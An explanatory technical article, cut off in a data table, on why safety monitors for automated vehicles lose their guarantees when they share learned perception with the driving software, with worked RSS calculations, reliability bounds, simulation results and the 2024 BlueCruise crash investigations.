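# Safety monitors that depend on the same learned perception they are meant to bound

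## Safety envelopes, monitors and the perception they rely on

An automated vehicle uses software to choose its path and speed from sensor data. This software is now too large, and contains too much machine learning, for engineers to prove that every choice it makes will be safe. Many designs therefore add a much simpler monitor, which checks each proposed action while the vehicle is moving and blocks or replaces any that break a fixed safety rule. Aircraft and robots use the same arrangement. Because the monitor is small, engineers can analyse it far more thoroughly than the software it checks. But the monitor needs a description of the vehicle's surroundings to apply its rule, and that description often comes from the same neural networks that the rest of the vehicle uses.

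Monitors are appealing largely because they make a very low accident rate easier to estimate. If the driving software creates a hazardous situation once every 10,000 km, and the monitor prevents an accident in 99 cases out of 100, accidents should happen about once every million kilometres. Measuring those two rates takes far less testing than measuring the accident rate directly. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, argue that this reasoning is flawed because the share of hazards a monitor catches depends on which hazards the driving software creates. They simulated a car driven by a neural network, with a lidar-based monitor that braked for obstacles, and tested the network at successive stages of its training. Extra training sometimes made the monitor less effective. It could even make the network a safer driver by itself but the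 whole car less safe, since the few hazards that remain may be the kinds a monitor handles worst.

### One driving cycle

A self-driving car is travelling on a motorway at 32 m/s, about 115 km/h, with a stopped car some way ahead in its lane. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) divides the self-driving car's work into three stages, called sense, plan and act.

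Most automated cars use some mix of cameras, radar and lidar. A camera records colour, texture and fine outline, which makes it the best of the three for telling a van from a road sign. However, it does not measure distance directly, and it performs worse in darkness or low sun. Radar measures distance by timing radio echoes and closing speed from their change in frequency. It measures both well, even in rain and fog, but captures an object's shape and exact direction only coarsely. Lidar times laser pulses to produce a cloud of points, each one a precise distance in a known direction. The points grow sparse far from the car, and snow, fog and spray also reflect the pulses.

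Neural networks turn these measurements into objects. A typical detector draws boxes around the things it has learned to recognise, gives each box a type and a confidence score, and drops the boxes whose score is too low. Tracking software links detections over time, and fusion software merges the results from different sensors. Together, these steps make up perception, and their output is the object list. The stopped car might appear as a single line: car, 150 m ahead, same lane, 1.8 m wide, speed zero. Perception reduces millions of pixels and many thousands of lidar points to a few dozen such lines, and later stages usually work from the lines alone.

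The planner runs next. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) divides it into three functions. The first picks a behaviour, such as staying in the lane or moving left. The second works out a trajectory that avoids the known obstacles and that the car can physically follow. The third converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. The monitor then compares the proposed action with its safety envelope, the set of actions or states that its designers consider safe. If the action lies inside the envelope, the command passes to the steering and brakes. If it lies outside, the monitor substitutes its own command, which for a stopped car ahead means braking. The whole cycle repeats many times a second.

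### The Simplex architecture

These monitors follow the general pattern of the Simplex architecture. It pairs a complex controller, which performs well but nobody can fully verify, with a simple controller that engineers have verified. A decision module chooses which one is in command. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the architecture to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

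Aviation offers working cases. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Boeing 777 runs a complex controller for highly optimised flight and a secondary controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the older design's envelope. In Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground, the trusted controller only rolls the aircraft and pulls up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that the complex controller in such a scheme can also be a human pilot.

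The guarantee comes from where the designer draws the switching boundary. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the usual definitions. Admissible states satisfy every safety constraint. Recoverable states are the admissible states from which the simple controller can keep the system recoverable indefinitely. A car travelling at motorway speed towards a wall 20 m away is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but that state is not recoverable because the car cannot stop in time. The decision module therefore has to switch to the simple controller while the state is still recoverable. A common method is to shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the state could move before the next decision.

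For a car approaching a fixed obstacle, one can calculate the boundary by hand. If the simple controller brakes at 6 m/s², a car at 32 m/s needs $32^2/(2 \times 6)$, or about 85 m, to stop. Any larger gap is recoverable. If the monitor decides ten times a second, the gap can close by about 3.2 m between decisions, so the boundary moves out to roughly 88.5 m. Real vehicles have more complicated dynamics, and drawing the boundary for them is still an active research problem. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (October 2026) reviews the trade-off in using conditions that engineers compute in advance, which take little computation to evaluate on the road but can make the system switch far earlier than it needs to.

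The proof also assumes that everything outside the two controllers works. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives the brakes as an example. If they fail during an emergency stop, a correct command from the safety layer will not stop the vehicle.

### A safe distance, worked through

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a safety envelope for road traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, as a mathematical reading of the legal duty to take reasonable care. Its first rule is not to hit anyone from behind, and the rule becomes a minimum gap between a rear car and the car in front of it:

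$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\,\rho)^2}{2\,b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_f}\right)$$

The symbols are:

- $d_{\min}$, the smallest safe gap, from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car;
- $v_r$ and $v_f$, the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- $\rho$, the rear car's response time;
- $a$, the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that response time;
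- $b_r$, the braking that the rear car will at least apply afterwards;
- $b_f$, the hardest braking to expect from the front car;
- $\max(0, \ldots)$, which replaces a negative result with zero.

The formula's four terms describe a worst case. The first two give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, when it may be speeding up. The third gives the distance it then needs to brake to a standstill from its new, higher speed. The last subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping, assuming it brakes as hard as the rule allows for.

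In the motorway case, $v_r$ = 32 m/s, $v_f$ = 0, the response time is 0.5 s, acceleration during the response is 2 m/s² and braking is 6 m/s². The car covers 16 m at its original speed during the half-second, plus 0.25 m from accelerating. It is then doing 33 m/s, and stopping from there takes $33^2/12$ = 90.75 m. The front car is already stationary, so there is nothing to subtract. The total is 107 m, about 22 m more than the bare stopping distance.

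Under RSS, the situation is dangerous if the gap falls below this figure. The car must then accelerate no harder than $a$ for the response time, and after that brake at $b_r$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the one in front. The gap must become unsafe before any collision, and the safe distance is defined so that responding this way from that moment prevents one.

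The proof depends on its assumptions, and it fails if the front car reverses or brakes harder than $b_f$. Assuming a higher $b_f$ lengthens the safe gap. If the front car were also doing 32 m/s and its hardest expected braking were 8 m/s², the safe gap would be 43 m. Setting $b_f$ to infinity treats every car ahead as stationary, which returns the gap to 107 m and makes normal traffic impossible. The choice of values depends partly on how much risk a society accepts, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them.

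RSS also works one object at a time. The monitor computes a limit on the car's acceleration for every other road user in its input and applies the strictest. This keeps the computation small, but the monitor computes no limit for a road user missing from its input.

### Integrity levels and how engineers split them

A correct formula can still run on faulty hardware or in buggy code. ISO 26262 is the main standard for such faults in road vehicles. It covers functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. The more dangerous a malfunction would be, the more rigorous the development it requires.

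Engineers list the hazardous events that a malfunction could cause and grade each for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4, how often the situation arises) and controllability (C1 to C3, where C3 means people can hardly control the outcome). A table turns the three grades into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table, in which the level depends on the sum of the three numbers. Ten gives ASIL D, nine C, eight B and seven A. Anything lower gets QM (quality management), which carries no safety rating. Certain self-steering failures rank as D, and the loss of both rear lights ranks as A.

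A requirement derived from an ASIL D goal is also ASIL D, and by default so is every component that must fulfil it. Meeting ASIL D is close to unworkable for a planner that contains many neural networks.

One solution is decomposition, in which ISO 26262 lets engineers replace one requirement with two redundant ones at lower levels, such as an ASIL D requirement with two at ASIL B. The standard also permits a split of any level into that same level plus QM. This suits a monitor, because the monitor can carry ASIL D while the planner drops to QM. Törngren and colleagues describe the same arrangement, in which the monitor is responsible for detecting violations and the planner may operate freely inside the bounds.

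*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) states two conditions for splitting a requirement between two elements. Each element must be able to satisfy the original requirement without the other, and the two must be "sufficiently independent". A shared power supply or piece of software can violate the second condition, because one fault then disables both elements. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the standard requires an analysis of such dependent failures before a split is accepted.

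How easily a design meets these conditions depends on what information the monitor needs. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) give an example from lane keeping in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*. Even a driver with both hands on the wheel cannot control a sudden extreme steering movement, so preventing it is an ASIL D task. A limiter on steering force prevents it without complex perception. The driver can correct the gentler errors that remain, so they are usually rated QM.

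Collision avoidance is harder without an attentive driver. The same paper describes the safety framework behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. In its simplified design, separate camera, radar and lidar channels each track objects, check a speed-dependent safe distance and can request emergency braking. Werling and colleagues conclude that each channel has to keep the full integrity level despite this redundancy, because every sensor sometimes misses things and so no channel meets the original requirement alone.

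### When nothing has malfunctioned

ISO 26262 has a large gap in its coverage of perception. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018), which contains the decomposition rules, expressly excludes the nominal performance of systems from its scope. A network can run exactly as its engineers built it, on working hardware, and still fail to detect a pedestrian in dark clothing.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers that case. It deals with hazards from functions that work as designed but are insufficient, either because the specification left something out or because the performance falls short. Under this standard, a perception component can contribute to a hazard even if it is rated QM under ISO 26262. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm analysed a hands-off driving feature that might switch on in unsuitable conditions. Under ISO 26262 it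 was rated QM because the driver remains responsible, but their ISO 21448 analysis found a hazard that could cause severe injury, with perception error as one possible cause.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts the other two standards to AI components and shifts much of the attention to training data and tools. Werling and colleagues find it useful but incomplete, because it assumes that someone has already turned an acceptable accident rate for the vehicle into an acceptable error rate for the network. They see no established method for doing so for cars that drive without supervision.

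All three standards are under revision, though the published editions still apply. A twelve-week ballot on a draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), part of the third edition of ISO 26262, opened on 14 October 2026. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2026), which contains the decomposition rules, was further behind, with comments on a working draft closing in March. The second edition of ISO 21448, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026), reached the working-draft stage in July. In October the committee registered ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), the first part of a new ISO 8800 series.

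None of these documents provides the information the monitor needs about its surroundings. To apply the 107 m rule in the motorway example, the monitor needs data showing that a car is there, how far away it is and that it is not moving. Jackson and colleagues point out that in the standard Simplex design, raw sensor data is converted into this information outside the safety controller, which uses the result without checking it. If the planner relies on the same result, the monitor and planner are no longer independent in the way that an ASIL D and QM split requires.

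## How a missed object passes through a monitor

Suppose perception fails to detect the stopped car in the motorway example, 150 m ahead in the same lane. Because the car is missing from the object list, the planner treats the lane as empty and proposes to continue at 32 m/s. The monitor uses the same list. With no object listed in the lane, the distance rule sets no limit, so the monitor approves the proposed speed.

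In symbols, let $L$ be the object list and $A_i$ the set of accelerations that the distance rule permits with respect to object $i$. The monitor permits

$$A = \bigcap_{i \in L} A_i$$

Each object on the list can only shrink this set. If the list is empty, the set contains every acceleration the car can produce.

After 1.3 s the gap is 107 m, the distance at which the rule should have triggered. At about 2 s it is 85 m, and from then on braking at 6 m/s² cannot prevent a crash. The car hits the obstacle at full speed at 4.7 s. By then, a monitor that runs ten times a second has approved more than 40 commands, all correctly according to the monitor's specification.

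Formal verification of the monitor can prove only that the car will not hit anything on the list of detected objects. Engineers would still have to show that the list includes every real obstacle in the path, which depends on the neural networks. The safety argument is therefore circular. Engineers add the monitor because they cannot verify the learned software, but the monitor's guarantee holds only when part of that software has worked.

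Jackson and colleagues therefore count perception in the trusted base, the part of a system that has to be right for the whole to be safe. They think a monitor that applies RSS to the car's full perception can intervene at the right times over a wide range of conditions, but doubt that anyone could verify it, because the perception it depends on is so complex.

### Which perception errors a margin can cover

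A missing object is only one way for perception to be wrong, and a safety envelope can absorb some of the others.

| Error | Motorway example | Effect on the distance rule | Can a margin cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position or speed slightly wrong | Perception puts the car 5 m too far away | Braking starts 5 m late | Yes, if engineers know the largest likely error |
| Late detection | The car joins the list at 80 m | Braking starts at once, with too little road left | Only while spare distance remains |
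| Wrong dismissal | A sensor picks up the car and software discards it as a road sign | No limit | No |
| Missed object | The car never joins the list | No limit | No |
| Ghost object | The list shows a car in an empty lane | Braking for nothing (a false intervention) | A margin makes it worse |

Perception errors are easy to handle when they are bounded. In the earlier example, both cars were travelling at 32 m/s and the safe gap was 43 m. If perception may overestimate the front car's speed by up to 2 m/s, the monitor should assume 30 m/s, and the safe gap grows to about 51 m. If the measured distance may also be up to 5 m too long, the monitor should require a measured gap of 56 m. The car then follows less closely, but the guarantee still holds.

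Several groups have turned this idea into general methods. *PURSS* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) extends RSS to account for perceptual uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Centric Assurance of ML-Based Perception* (Czarnecki) sorts that uncertainty into misclassifications, under-classifications and quantitative errors. A monitor can account for quantitative errors directly by adding metres to the safe distance. It can also handle doubt about an object's type by applying the strictest limit among the possible types, but both remedies require perception to have detected the object.

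A fixed worst case can make the gap impractically long, so *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) uses a risk threshold. The chosen envelope may be smaller than the one the car would need if it could observe everything, but the probability of this must stay below the threshold.

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) gives the most explicit account of what such a guarantee requires. A control barrier function is a function $h$ of the system's state $x$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The controller must choose an input $u$ that keeps $h$ from falling faster than $\alpha(h)$, a limit that shrinks to zero at the edge. The system can therefore approach the edge only more and more slowly,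 and it never crosses.

Dean and colleagues consider a controller that does not know $x$. It has a measurement $y$, such as a camera image, and an estimate $\hat{x}$ that a learned model computes from it. If the estimate is never off by more than $\epsilon(y)$, the following condition keeps the true state safe:

$$L_f h(\hat{x}) + L_g h(\hat{x})\,u - \epsilon(y)\,\big(K_1 + K_2 + K_3\lVert u\rVert\big) \;\ge\; -\alpha(h(\hat{x}))$$

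The first two terms give the rate at which $h$ changes without any input and the rate that the input adds. The constants $K_1$, $K_2$ and $K_3$ bound how quickly $L_f h$, $\alpha(h)$ and $L_g h$ can vary between neighbouring states. Multiplying them by $\epsilon$ gives the largest error that a wrong estimate could introduce into the calculation, and the controller has to leave that much margin. As $\epsilon$ falls to zero, the condition reduces to the ordinary one.

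In a simplified example, a car sets its speed $v$ directly and must keep its gap $d$ to an obstacle above 5 m. Then $h = d - 5$, and with $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$ the ordinary condition is $v \le 0.5(d - 5)$. At a measured gap of 50 m, the car may travel at up to 22.5 m/s. If the measurement can be wrong by up to 4 m, the robust condition is $v \le 0.5(d - 5 - 4)$, and the limit drops to 20.5 m/s.

Now suppose perception misses the obstacle and reports that the road is clear to the end of its 200 m range. The obstacle could be anywhere in that range, so treating the miss as a distance error requires $\epsilon$ to be 200 m. The speed limit is then below zero, so a margin large enough to cover a missed object would keep the car from ever moving.

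The theorem's assumptions exclude this case. Dean and colleagues assume that the error has a known bound and that each measurement corresponds to exactly one state. A pedestrian in dark clothing at night can break the second assumption, because the image may be almost identical to one of an empty road. Their demonstration uses a simulated Segway.

Late detection falls between a bounded error and a miss. A car at 32 m/s that holds its speed for a 0.5 s response and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 101 m to stop. If perception first detects a stopped vehicle at 120 m, the car stops in time. If it first detects the vehicle at 80 m, the car covers 16 m while responding, brakes over the remaining 64 m, and hits the vehicle at 16 m/s (58 km/h). With detection at 40 m, the impact speed is 27 m/s. The monitor responds correctly in each case, but detection at 80 m comes less than a second after the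 last point at which the car could have stopped in time.

If the perception software wrongly discards an object that the sensors picked up, the monitor misses it too. Detectors discard boxes with low confidence scores, and later stages discard objects that seem irrelevant. Tracking can also lose information about an object that stays on the list. *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) describes how an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 ignored an object's tracking history whenever the object's classification changed. The sensors had picked up the pedestrian 5.6 s before impact, but the classification kept switching between vehicle, bicycle and other, and the software never established the pedestrian's path.

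### A complex channel and a possibly perfect one

The mathematical case for pairing a complex system with a simple one comes from nuclear power. Sizewell B, a British plant, has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary one runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults, so its target was to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times the reactor needs shutting down. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler, and engineers might plausibly claim that its design has no faults.

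Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary channels is a mistake. If each fails on one demand in 1,000, both will usually fail together on more than one demand in a million, because a demand that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows that multiplication is legitimate when the probability for one channel is the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. The paper uses this probability, $p_B$, for the simple channel B, and multiplies it by $p_A$, the probability that the complex channel A fails on a given demand.

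Their proof is short. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails every time A does. So

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le P(A \text{ fails and } B \text{ is imperfect}) = p_A \times p_B$$

The equality holds because B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design. Learning that fact gives no information about whether A will fail on today's demand, but learning that B has just failed would suggest that today's demand is hard.

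In their worked example, A fails on one demand in 1,000 and the assessors give B a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, so the product is $10^{-5}$. They then add another $10^{-5}$ for causes that could defeat both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement, for a total of about $2 \times 10^{-5}$. This allowance also covers any link between the assessors' doubts about $p_A$ and $p_B$, neither of which they know exactly. For instance, a failure of A in testing may suggest that the developers misread the requirements, which would raise doubts about B too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, later reworked the analysis for a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

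A vehicle monitor differs a little from a reactor trip, since the planner drives continuously and the monitor steps in when something goes wrong. Littlewood and Rushby adapt the bound to this arrangement:

$$\text{failure rate} \le M_1 + F_A \times P_B$$

Here $F_A$ is the rate at which the main channel fails dangerously, $P_B$ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and $M_1$ is the rate of dangerous failures in anything the two share, such as sensors. $F_A$ excludes the failures counted in $M_1$. Littlewood and Rushby expect $M_1$ to be much smaller than $F_A$, and they think suitable design can make it very small. That is reasonable for a shared fuel gauge, but when the channels share all of perception, $M_1$ is the rate of safety-relevant misses that both inherit.

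Suppose, for illustration, that the driving software creates 100 hazards per million kilometres and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. If the two share nothing, the upper bound is 0.1 accidents per million kilometres. If 10 of the 100 hazards come from shared misses, the bound is $10 + 90 \times 0.001$, or 10.09. That is about a hundred times worse, and proving the monitor perfect would lower it by less than 1%. The real rate could be below this bound, but not below 10, because both channels fail every time a shared miss occurs.

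Even a monitor with perfect code can check a property that is a poor guide to the outside world. Littlewood and Rushby illustrate this with American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled in 1997. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as evidence of faulty data and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The roll rates were real. The monitor had worked as specified, but a high roll rate was a poor indicator of a fault. How well a property matches the outside world varies from one occasion to the next, so engineers can't call the property perfect and can only give it a reliability figure. The same applies when a monitor checks that the lane ahead is empty.

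Designers can also introduce a shared part while trying to prevent false alarms. In 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because the tanks that fed them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device measured fuel levels and could generate a low-fuel warning, but the warning computer ignored that device unless both main fuel computers had failed, and the logic wrongly classified one of them as healthy. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers ranked the main computers higher because they had more sensor data and so could measure fuel levels more accurately. A car designer has the same reason to let the monitor use the car's best perception system.

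### How training changes a monitor's usefulness

Even a monitor with its own sensor can become less effective as the driving network trains, and Terrosi and colleagues measured this loss in simulation. Their network turned camera-style input directly into driving commands, and they saved five versions of it during training. Their monitor used lidar and no machine learning. It compared two successive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object, and it braked if the gap was too short.

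Each version drove 2,400 test trips in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, covering every combination of 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations. Every trip ran first without the monitor, until the car crashed or reached its destination. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed the same actions with the monitor switched on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. They define the monitor's coverage as the share of crashes it prevented.

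The table compares the second version of the network with the fifth, the two that crashed least on their own.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
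| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

In every kind of traffic, the later network drove better on its own, but the complete car crashed more often. With twice as many vehicles, the network alone had 26% fewer crashes, while the car with its monitor had 18% more. An engineer who measured coverage on the second version and assumed it still held for the fifth would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre on average, but the actual figure was 0.174.

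These cars crashed every few kilometres, far more often than any road vehicle would, and Terrosi and colleagues offer the result only as proof that the effect can occur. Training also made the complete car safer in normal traffic, where its crash rate fell from 0.228 per kilometre with the first version to 0.125 with the fifth. The set-up favoured the monitor, because its false alarms could not cause a crash. The monitor had its own lidar, so shared perception cannot explain the fall in coverage. A monitor that does share perception is subject to the same effect, and it also has zero coverage of a class of hazards from the start.

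### Model-centred assurance

Jha, Rushby and Shankar conclude that engineers should focus mainly on the world model, their term for all the information the vehicle's software has about its surroundings, including the object list. They divide the safety case into two questions: whether the model is accurate, and whether the chosen action is safe if the model is accurate. Conventional software can check the second, for example by using RSS. Most of the remaining risk then comes from inaccuracies in the model.

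Jha and colleagues accept that the monitor will share perception with the planner because they see problems with the alternatives. If a monitor builds its own model with conventional software, the model will probably be cruder than the planner's, since otherwise the planner could use it too, and a cruder model would cause false alarms. If the monitor uses its own neural networks, engineers still have to assure neural networks, and these would deserve less trust than the main ones because they would get less development and testing. Jha and colleagues still see a role for separate monitors with their own sensing in last-second braking and in checking that the vehicle is operating in the conditions it was designed for. But such monitors have no information about the planner's intentions. A lane-keeping monitor could steer a car back towards a cyclist whom the planner was deliberately giving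 extra room.

Jha and colleagues allow the model to be inexact as long as it is "safely approximate", meaning that any action that is safe in the model is also safe in the world, though not necessarily the reverse. A model may wrongly place a vehicle in the hidden space behind a truck, because that error only makes the car drive more cautiously. A model that omits a real car is not safely approximate, because an action that is safe in the model could hit that car.

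One proposal for keeping the model accurate is to reverse the usual direction of perception. The software uses its current model to predict what the sensors will report next, then uses the difference between the prediction and the actual report to correct the model. Small differences suggest that the model is accurate. A large difference means that a sensor has failed, the model is wrong or something unexpected has happened, and a slower reasoning layer works out which. If an overturned truck hides several cars that were already in the model, their disappearance produces a large difference even when the detector does not recognise the truck.

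This helps much less with objects that perception never detects than with those it has already detected. Jha and colleagues give an example. If the networks cannot detect red cars, the model contains no red cars, the software predicts none, and the sensors' output confirms the prediction. The stopped car on the motorway could go unnoticed in the same way. Comparing predictions with raw pixels might reveal it, but Jha and colleagues expect comparison to work better at about the level of detected objects, where an undetected car leaves nothing to compare.

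They propose finding such blind spots before release by driving the perception software through a few million simulated miles and comparing the model it builds of its surroundings with the simulated world. They argue that this takes far less driving than proving an accident rate, because the tests only have to find faults that persist over a whole region of inputs. This argument is hard to apply to neural networks, whose blind spots may be as narrow as one unusual vehicle at one angle. The proposal was conceptual and included no case study.

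### What the monitor still catches

Supporters of these monitors can fairly reply that most dangerous moments do not involve a missed object. The planner may have a stopped car on its list of detected objects and still brake too late, or it may pull into too small a gap. A monitor that reads the same list will catch both mistakes.

In *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (2022), Popov, Buerkle and colleagues at City, University of London and Intel use a probability model to estimate how overlooked hazards affect the chance of an accident. The modelled car moves between normal driving and hazards. It may perceive a hazard at once, perceive it late or miss it, and each path has some chance of ending in an accident. They took the frequency of hazards from drone recordings of German motorways, counting any moment when a car could hit another within five seconds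 under pessimistic assumptions about braking and acceleration. By that broad definition, a new hazard began about 18 seconds after the last one ended.

Over 9,100 hours, slightly more than a year of nonstop driving, this comes to roughly 1.5 million hazards. If perception overlooks one in 10,000, it misses about 150 of them. Popov and colleagues find that a car that responds perfectly to every hazard it immediately perceives has an almost 2% chance of an accident in that time. If one in a million of those perceived hazards ends in an accident instead, the chance rises above 80%. A monitor that handles perceived hazards well therefore prevents many accidents, even if it does nothing about the overlooked ones.

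The 2% figure is much less secure. It rests on the assumption that an overlooked hazard leads directly to an accident at most 5 times in 100,000, and that one perceived late does so once or twice in 10,000. Popov and colleagues had no data for these probabilities and tried a range of values. Such low values may suit a car that drifts a little too close and then moves away, but not a stationary car in the same lane, where a lasting miss almost always ends in a crash. How long perception overlooks a hazard also has almost no effect in the model, because the chance of an accident is a fixed input that does not grow with the delay. The chance of overlooking a hazard matters much more. At 5 in 10,000, the probability of an accident rises to about 8%, and Popov and colleagues cite an estimate of 1 in 100 for real perception systems.

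The monitor also becomes less valuable as planners improve. The car in the earlier example has 100 hazards per million kilometres, of which 10 are shared misses and 90 are planning errors. A monitor that stops 99% of the planning errors cuts accidents from 100 to 10.9, a large reduction for a simple piece of software. If a better planner makes only 9 errors over the same distance, the monitor prevents fewer than half of the 19 accidents that would otherwise happen. With the monitor in place, the better planner lowers the total only from 10.9 to 10.1, because the 10 shared misses remain.

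## Crashes into stationary vehicles with shared emergency-braking sensors

Many cars on sale today have both partial driving automation and automatic emergency braking, and the two often depend on the same camera and radar. In early 2024, two such cars drove into stationary vehicles at motorway speed without braking, and three people died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, covers both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

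Each car was a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed on mapped motorways while the driver watches the road with hands off the wheel. Within BlueCruise, adaptive cruise control (ACC) does part of a planner's job by holding the driver's chosen speed and slowing behind slower traffic. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) acts as a monitor, but it does less than a monitor that enforces RSS because it brakes only when it predicts an imminent collision and does not maintain a safe gap. The driver is the last safeguard and the only one that does not depend on the car's sensors.

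### The San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda CR-V that was stationary in its lane. The Ford struck it from behind at full speed, about 75 mph (33 m/s), and the Honda's driver died. The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds before the crash. Another motorist had just changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford's driver was looking mainly at the central screen, which was showing directions to a charging station, and looked at the road for a total of one second at most in the last five seconds before the crash.

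Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E was travelling at 72 mph (32 m/s) on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. Roadworks had lowered the limit there to 45 mph, although Ford's map data still gave 55. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius, killing the drivers of both stopped cars. NTSB estimates that the Ford's driver had a blood alcohol level about twice the legal limit, and thinks the driver was probably using a phone held in front of the windscreen.

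Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked or steered away before impact. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) was switched on in both cars but did not request braking in either.

### One set of sensors, two thresholds

Both functions relied on a camera behind the windscreen and radar behind the front bumper. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened its own investigation into these cars. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) confirms that ACC and AEB each combined the two sensors to detect and classify objects.

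Ford set the two functions to treat stationary vehicles differently. Above 65 mph, ACC did not slow for a stationary vehicle even if the sensors detected it. NHTSA puts the threshold at 62 mph, but both crashes happened well above either speed. "Stationary" here meant that the sensors had never registered the vehicle as moving. ACC could still respond to a car that braked to a halt in front of the Ford, because its earlier movement had already identified it as a vehicle. The owner's manual did not mention the cut-off.

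AEB had no such cut-off and could respond to vehicles at any speed the car could reach. The software fused the camera and radar data to give the vehicle ahead a confidence score from 0 to 5, and AEB braked only at 5. A separate function, forward collision warning, sounded an alert and needed no minimum score.

BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph. Between 65 and 80 mph, AEB was therefore the car's only automatic protection against a vehicle that had been stationary all along. But Ford told NTSB that, at high speed and at night, it would not expect current AEB systems using camera and radar to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake. Ford thus expected neither BlueCruise nor AEB to respond reliably in those conditions, so avoiding a crash depended on the driver.

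A monitor is most valuable where the planner is weakest, but in these cars both were weak in the same situation because the sensors could not reliably tell a stopped car from other fixed objects at long range. Ford therefore made adaptive cruise control ignore stationary vehicles at high speed and made automatic emergency braking wait for strong evidence. As a result, the two functions can fail together without sharing a software fault.

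### The last two seconds in Philadelphia

The control unit that ran BlueCruise stored five readings a second for the last two seconds before the Philadelphia crash. The table below summarises them. The distances to the Elantra are calculated from the Ford's recorded speed. The last column estimates how fast the Ford would still have hit the Elantra if AEB had requested full braking at that moment, assuming, as in an NTSB calculation, braking at 1 g (9.8 m/s²) and a 0.2 s delay while the brakes build up force.

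| Time before impact | Distance to the Elantra | Fused camera and radar output | Confidence | Impact speed with full braking from then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 64 m | Moving vehicle 71 m ahead, about 5 m to the right | 0 | 0 (stops in time) |
| 1.8 s | 57 m | The same moving vehicle | 0 | 6 mph |
| 1.6 s to 0.6 s (six readings) | 51 m to 19 m | No vehicle | 0 | 25 mph to 62 mph |
| 0.4 s | 13 m | Stationary vehicle 15 m ahead | 0 | 67 mph |
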